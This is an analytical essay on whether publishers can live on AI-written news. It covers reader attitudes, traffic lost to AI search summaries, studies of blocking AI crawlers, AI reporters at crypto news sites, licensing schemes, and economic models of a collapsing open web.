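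### Comparing what people say with what they do

Swiss results differed greatly depending on whether researchers asked people about AI-written news or had them rate articles without knowing how they were made. In a 2023 survey cited by Gilardi and colleagues, only 29% of people said they would read news written entirely by AI, compared with 84% for news made without it. A year later, readers who didn't know which kind they had been given rated the two about equally.

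Neither result predicts what would happen if a newspaper started using AI openly. The survey probably exaggerates readers' resistance, because people have to imagine an AI-written article and may picture one that nobody has checked. The blind test doesn't measure that resistance. A newspaper that hides its use of AI, as most that use it seem to do, can expect results similar to the blind test's until its readers find out. They may then be angrier about being misled than they would have been about a label.

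The experiments on behaviour suggest that fewer readers leave immediately than their stated dislike of AI would predict. People's worries about AI didn't stop them from using Süddeutsche Zeitung more, and a labelled AI image didn't stop people from asking for a newsletter. But neither experiment tested whether people would keep paying for articles written by AI.

A publisher could test whether readers will accept AI-written news by splitting its subscribers randomly into two equal groups for five months. One group would get clearly labelled AI-written reports on routine news, such as council meetings and company results, while the other would get journalists' versions of the same stories. The publisher would then compare how many people in each group had cancelled. Editors would have to check both versions equally carefully, or readers could leave because of errors and the publisher could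 wrongly blame the label.

If about 96.5% of subscribers normally stay for five months, as in the German experiment, the publisher would need roughly 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point fall in retention. With the same 80% chance, a small-town paper with 600 subscribers could detect only a fall of about 5.5 points or more, so it would have to run the test jointly with other papers to detect a smaller one. A six-month test would also miss the damage from a serious mistake discovered after it ended.

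## How to judge whether a publisher can live on AI-written news

Cheap articles help a publisher only if people still visit its site, subscribe or pay for the content in some other way. You can judge whether a publisher can live on AI-written news by listing its sources of income, estimating how much of each depends on visits from search engines, and working out how much income would be left if those visits fell.

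Suppose a site publishes 300 AI-written reports a month at $13 each, the cost of the checked meeting report in the earlier example. It spends $3,900, earns $5,000 from a million views at $5 per thousand, and makes a profit of $1,100. If 60% of the views come from search and AI summaries reduce those by half, the site has 700,000 views left and loses $400. It could become profitable again by dropping the checks, which make up nearly all of its costs.

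An AI summary is an answer written by a search engine or chatbot that may save the user from visiting the source. It serves the same purpose as a rewritten article, but readers see it first. A publisher that automates rewriting is therefore trying to earn money from something the search engine already provides for free.

### How many visits AI summaries take

Pew Research Center tracked Americans' browsing in March 2025 and found that people clicked a result on 8% of Google searches that produced an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. They ended their session on 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of those without, according to UCLA Anderson Review. These figures probably overstate the effect of summaries, because Google shows them more often for simple questions, which may lead to fewer clicks even without a summary. The data are also more than a year and a half old.

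The estimated effect on Wikipedia is smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found that Google's summaries, called AI Overviews, reduced daily traffic to the affected articles by about 15%. That covers only visits directly from search engines, not any further Wikipedia pages those visitors would have opened. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, but a news site that lost 15% of its search visits would also lose the ad revenue from them.

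Many of the pages that Google's AI summaries cite depend on ads. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) collected 61,212 links cited by the summaries over 40 days, and just over half led to pages with visible ads. Sport accounted for 34% of the links, entertainment for 17%, and business and finance for 13%. Match reports and company results are among the easiest news to automate, so the cheapest AI-written articles may also be among the easiest for a summary to replace. Google's own search ads still appeared alongside the summaries, so Google can still earn money from a search that no longer sends anyone to a publisher.

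A site can gain visits from search even when a smaller share of users click. *Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, by Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues, presents a model in which AI summaries make each user less likely to click but can show a site to more people. If 1,000 users see a site in search results and 15% click, it gets 150 visits. If summaries show it to 2,000 users and 8% click, it gets 160. Its exposure has to nearly double to make up for the lower click rate, which is a lot to expect for a site whose articles resemble many others.

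### What chatbots send back

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026), which summarises the Reuters Institute's latest survey, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news has grown worldwide but stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain over the past year. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often click through to the sources. Self-reported habits are unreliable, so a publisher should check its own visitor records before counting on those clicks.

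ChatGPT also sent people to a different mix of websites than Google did, according to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which compared the two in American desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025. A publisher that loses visits from Google therefore can't assume that ChatGPT will replace them.

About a fifth of traffic to the websites of News UK, which publishes the Times and the Sun, was non-human over six months, according to *Fifth of News UK website traffic was 'non-human' in past six months* (Tobitt, 2026). The company blocks 6% of its total traffic as harmful bots. At the same share of non-human traffic, a site with a million recorded visits would have only about 800,000 from people who might see an ad or subscribe.

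### What happened when publishers blocked AI crawlers

Many publishers have used a file called robots.txt to tell AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away, though crawlers can ignore it. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) studied whether blocking crawlers changed publishers' traffic, and what else publishers did after ChatGPT appeared.

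Their main sample was 30 large news sites, including CNN, the New York Times and the BBC. They combined daily visit estimates from the analytics company Similarweb with figures from its competitor Semrush and browsing records from American households. They used archived copies of the sites to see when each publisher had blocked AI crawlers and how its pages had changed, and a database of job advertisements to see whom it was trying to hire.

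The study estimated the effect of blocking the crawlers with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose one newspaper blocks them and its weekly visits fall from 100,000 to 95,000, while visits to a similar newspaper that doesn't block them rise from 100,000 to 102,000. The first newspaper lost 5%, but without the block it might have gained 2%, so the estimated effect is a fall of about 7%. This estimate is reliable only if both newspapers' traffic would have changed by the same percentage without the block.

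The publishers blocked crawlers at different times from mid-2023 onwards, so Zhao and Berman could compare each one with publishers that hadn't blocked crawlers yet or never did. They used data only up to May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, so that these summaries wouldn't distort the comparison.

The first version of the paper estimated that blocking reduced total visits by 23%. By April 2026 the estimate was about 7% over the first six weeks, with a margin of error from about 1% to 13%. Semrush and the household records gave similar figures, but neither was statistically significant. The estimate also stopped being significant after about 20 weeks. Sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic showed no sign of a loss.

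The researchers tested whether chance or timing could explain the result. Traffic had not been falling before the blocks, and when they assigned made-up blocking dates, the estimated effects centred on zero. Of the 24 publishers that blocked crawlers, 19 had made no other change to their robots.txt file around that time.

Even so, an effect this large and fast is hard to explain. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But chatbots sent news sites very little traffic in 2023, and blocking a crawler doesn't remove articles that an LLM has already learned from. With only 30 publishers, a few unusual ones could affect the result. The study gives a large publisher reason to test blocking before relying on it, but it isn't strong evidence that blocking does lasting damage.

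### Traffic, pages and newsroom jobs

News traffic fell with or without blocking. Zhao and Berman found that visits dropped by about 13% after August 2024, relative to visits to 100 large retail websites. Most of the fall was in direct visits, from people who typed the address or used a bookmark, so clicks lost to Google's summaries can't explain most of it. Search visits also fell after May 2024. People may have been turning to chatbots, but many were also leaving news sites for social media and video. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, the share of people using news websites and apps fell from 63% in 2021 to 51% in 2026.

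The publishers didn't respond by mass-producing text. Compared with the retail sites, their pages had 31% fewer of the code elements that mark articles and sections, though that result was barely statistically significant. They had 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, and 50% more advertising and tracking code. These counts are a rough guide to how much journalism a site publishes, because a redesign can change the number of elements without changing the number of stories. But archived web addresses also showed no increase in articles. These are large publishers with reputations to protect, so they may have behaved differently from small sites and content farms.

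The study also found no sign that publishers were cutting editorial hiring more than other hiring. Job advertisements of both kinds declined after ChatGPT's release, but those for writers, editors and similar roles declined more slowly. The study measured this as a relative gain of about 7.6 editorial advertisements a month per publisher. For example, if a publisher cut its other advertisements from 40 to 30 and its editorial ones from 10 to 8, the method would record a relative gain of eight, even though editorial advertisements had fallen by a fifth.

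Job advertisements also don't show layoffs, and the study mostly covers a period when AI was much less capable. The newer evidence comes from individual companies and is mixed. McClatchy has laid off journalists, but Newsquest, a British regional publisher, has created 36 jobs for "AI-assisted" reporters, according to The Mill, a Manchester news outlet that competes with some of its titles. Those jobs add to employment only if Newsquest didn't cut ordinary reporting jobs to pay for them. A proper update would track the number of journalists on the payroll at the same publishers from 2022 to 2026, and compare those that automated early with those that didn't.

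### Cryptocurrency news

Cryptocurrency news is one of the clearest cases where AI appears to have replaced reporters. *Crypto news sites using AI to produce content* (Roush, 2026) summarises a Press Gazette investigation, which found that Decrypt and Crypto News appeared to have replaced staff with AI reporters. An author called "Decrypt Agent" first appeared on Decrypt in March 2026. In July the site laid off several writers, and by 20 October the agent had written 625 articles.

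That is about three articles a day. One busy human reporter could write that many short news items, so the agent's output alone doesn't account for the work of several writers. Decrypt may also have published less, given more work to the remaining staff or used AI under other names. Counting all of its articles before and after July would show which.

The whole sector was also shrinking. CoinTelegraph laid off staff, and former employees and others told Press Gazette about cuts at several other sites. *The State of Crypto Media*, a newsletter from a public relations agency, reports that Blockworks closed its news division in October 2025 to concentrate on data and analysis. It says Google removed CoinTelegraph from its search results the same month and that the site lost about 90% of its readers. A site that lost that many readers would have to cut costs whether or not it had AI.

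Crypto journalism has always followed the market's booms and busts, as CJR describes, so reporters would probably have lost jobs in a downturn even without LLMs. But a site that lays off half its writers can now use LLMs to keep up its output, which may lead managers to lay off more people.

Heavy use of AI also came before the 2026 layoffs. In the first half of 2025, AI wrote 55% of articles at Investing.com, 49% at The Defiant, 18% at Benzinga, 13% at CoinDesk and 10% at Bitcoin News, as estimated by the public relations firm Chainstory and reported in *Nearly half of crypto stories written by AI* (Roush, 2025). The headline's "nearly half" describes the heaviest users, since the simple average of the five sites is 29%. If AI were the main cause of job losses, the sites that used it most should have cut the most reporters, after allowing for each site's lost revenue.

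AI doesn't have to lead to layoffs. The Defiant, which specialises in decentralised finance and had an editorial team of about seven, used an AI service called DeepNewz to cover general crypto news. The Defiant said this let its reporters spend all their time on specialist stories instead of chasing the big ones that brought in traffic, but it had reason to present its own partnership well.

Some crypto publishers may also depend less on readers than other news sites do. *Crypto news sites take down posts critical of crypto PR* (Tani, 2026) reports Chainstory's claim that many press release services were paid to promote risky or dubious projects, and often guaranteed coverage on news sites. If a project pays a site $200 to publish its announcement, the site makes money even if nobody reads it. That income could fund AI-written news, but the news would mainly serve to carry advertisements.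 Decrypt's 625 articles don't show whether replacing writers was profitable. Its human visitor numbers and revenue since July, compared with those of similar sites that kept their writers, would be a much better guide.

### What publishers have tried

The table compares the main strategies. Most reported results describe how much publishers produce or what they have agreed to do, not how much they earn.

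| Strategy | Example | Reported result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut staff and automate | Quartz | One reporter produces more than 50 stories a day | Summaries can replace the stories |
| Hire AI-assisted reporters | Newsquest | 36 such jobs created | More stories may not bring more readers |
| Sell exclusive reporting by subscription | New York Times | 420,000 more digital subscribers | Few people pay for news |
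| License content to AI companies | Le Monde | Deals covering three major LLMs | The fees may not cover the cost of reporting |

The business site Quartz has gone furthest in cutting the cost of a story. One AI-assisted reporter produces most of the site, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026). Fifty stories in an eight-hour day leave less than ten minutes for each. At $40 an hour, a story costs about $6.40 and needs 1,280 views to break even at $5 per thousand views. A well-known site could reach that, but ten minutes leaves no time to call anyone and barely enough to check a draft.

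A publisher can also earn money for a while from a reputation that earlier reporters built. *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline* (Waugh, 2026) describes an AI-generated reporter as a tactic of companies that practise "parasite SEO", the use of an established site's search ranking to promote other pages. The income can last only as long as search engines and readers trust the site.

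Subscriptions protect a publisher better, because subscribers can go straight to the site. Pachal reported in November 2026 that the New York Times had added 420,000 digital subscribers. But the Times also sells games and recipes, and few papers have a newsroom of its size. Its growth therefore doesn't show that reporting alone will support a local paper. The small rise in retention at Süddeutsche Zeitung suggests that trust may help keep subscribers.

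Most people don't pay for any online news. Across 20 richer countries, 17% did so in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, compared with 18% the year before. In the United States, the share fell four percentage points to 16%. At that rate, about 640 households in a town of 4,000 households would pay for online news. An independent paper charging $10 a month would need about 520 of them to cover one reporter's median salary, and many of those households may already be paying for a national paper.

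### How licence fees could work

Licensing lets a publisher earn money from an AI answer even if the reader never visits the publisher's site. Le Monde has deals covering three major LLMs, according to *How Le Monde is 'fiercely defending' journalism from bad bots* (Tobin, 2026). Smaller publishers may struggle to negotiate their own deals, but they can charge AI crawlers for access through systems run by Cloudflare and Amazon, as *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes.

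Charging for each crawl can badly underprice a story. Suppose a crawler collects the council-contract story once and a chatbot uses it in 10,000 answers, which replace 1,000 visits worth 4 cents each. The publisher loses $40, and a 1-cent crawl fee recovers almost none of it. The same paper argues that payments should follow the facts and comments an AI answer uses, because nobody reads the whole article any more.

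One proposed way to divide such payments uses Shapley values, which pay each source its average contribution across every order in which the sources could be added. If an answer is worth $1 and only the original story can produce it, the original gets the whole dollar. If a rewritten copy would work just as well, whichever source comes first adds the full dollar and the other adds nothing, so each gets 50 cents on average. With one original and nine such copies, the original gets 10 cents and the copies get 90 cents between them. A payment system meant to discourage rewriting therefore has to identify who published the information first, or it will reward the copies.

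A publisher's bargaining power with AI companies also matters. *Market Design for AI* (2026) proposes an intermediary that negotiates with an AI company on behalf of many content owners and divides the royalties among them. In its model, this secures the owners a share of the value their work creates. The model assumes that everyone has full information, including the value of each work, which real negotiators wouldn't have.

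### Chan's model of a collapsing web

*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) models what happens when AI answers divert visits from publishers in general, whereas most of these strategies treat lost visits as one publisher's problem. Visits fund new content and help search engines identify good sources. An AI company benefits from keeping users on its own service but bears only part of the harm when publishers can no longer afford to report, so it sends them too few visits.

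Costly information can then become "subcritical", meaning it no longer earns enough to replace itself. As a made-up example, suppose each investigation costs $3,000 and brings in $3,600 from visits, and publishers spend all of that on new investigations. Each investigation then pays for 1.2 more. If AI answers take 30% of the visits, income per investigation falls to $2,520, which pays for only 0.84 of a new one. After ten rounds, 100 investigations shrink to about 17. With these figures, the decline begins once publishers lose more than a sixth of their visits.

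Search can also get worse, because fewer visits give a search engine less evidence about which sources people find useful. More people then turn to AI. All this can happen even if publishers tell the truth, AI answers are accurate and users behave rationally, so making chatbots more accurate wouldn't solve the problem.

Chan proposes four remedies. Visitor-replacement royalties would compensate publishers for visits lost to AI answers, and keystone-topic compensation would presumably support subjects on which much other information depends, such as courts or local government. The other two would help replace the lost evidence about quality. Audited provenance would verify where information came from, so in the Shapley example the payment could go to the paper that found the story instead of the nine sites that copied it. Human-information audits would presumably use people to check the quality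 of sources.

### Why competition could make it worse

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, reaches a similar result with a separate model that also allows publishers to block AI companies. A publisher can stay open to crawlers or close itself off and rely on subscriptions or licences:

income if open = r(1 − e)θ

income if closed = ωθ − κ

Here θ is the quality of the publisher's content, e is the share of the content's value that the AI company keeps without sending a visit, and κ is the fixed cost of closing. Income per unit of quality is r from search visits when e is zero, and ω from subscriptions and other alternatives. Publishers with better content gain more from the alternatives but pay the same fixed cost, so they leave first.

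In Peyronnet's numerical example, r is 1, ω is 0.6 and κ is 0.3. The best publisher, with a quality of 1, would earn 0.3 by closing, so it leaves once AI companies keep more than 70% of the value. The open web starts shrinking long before that, from 92% of the content it could support if AI companies kept nothing to about a third at 70%. Above about 74%, old content is lost faster than new content replaces it, and the open web eventually disappears.

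A single AI company that cared about its long-term interests would keep 54%. Two competing companies would each keep 62%, and 50 would each keep 72%, because each gets the full benefit of taking more but bears only part of the damage. If seven or more companies thought only about the present, each would keep everything and the open web would collapse. Peyronnet chose these values to illustrate the model, so they don't predict when a collapse might happen.

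Royalties alone don't remove this incentive to take too much, so Peyronnet also suggests that AI companies commit to sending a minimum number of visits back, or leave the full data behind a link. Another proposal is to base licence fees on how much new content a publisher produces, so that the fees fund new reporting rather than old archives.

### What would weaken the prediction

Income that doesn't depend on visits makes Chan's kind of collapse less likely. In the investigation example, suppose half of the $3,600 came from subscribers who would pay regardless of how many visits the publisher got. Publishers could then lose a third of their visits, instead of a sixth, before the number of investigations started to fall. If subscribers covered the full $3,000 cost, losing visits couldn't stop the reporting.

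Licence fees from AI companies can also keep the number of investigations steady. If AI answers took 30% of visits and publishers had no subscribers, this would require a fee of $480 per investigation. Replacing all the lost income would require $1,080. AI companies might be willing to pay the smaller sum to keep getting new information, but each would prefer its competitors to pay.

Reporting could survive the collapse of the open web. In Peyronnet's model, publishers that close themselves to crawlers disappear from the open web but can still earn from subscribers. Those subscribers would continue to get good reporting, while everyone else would get poorer sources and AI answers based on them. A site that depended on rewriting open news would have less and less material to use.

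The evidence so far doesn't show that the decline Chan describes has begun. Zhao and Berman found that traffic fell, but mostly in direct visits, and they found no clear shift away from editorial hiring. Their data largely predate widespread AI search, however, and reporting could decline slowly as publishers leave jobs unfilled. Direct subscribers may also offer less protection than the example suggests, because many discover a newspaper through its free articles. The Reuters Institute partly blames stagnating subscriptions on the falling use of publishers' own sites and apps. A newspaper can keep many of its subscribers for years after search visits fall and still struggle to replace those who cancel.
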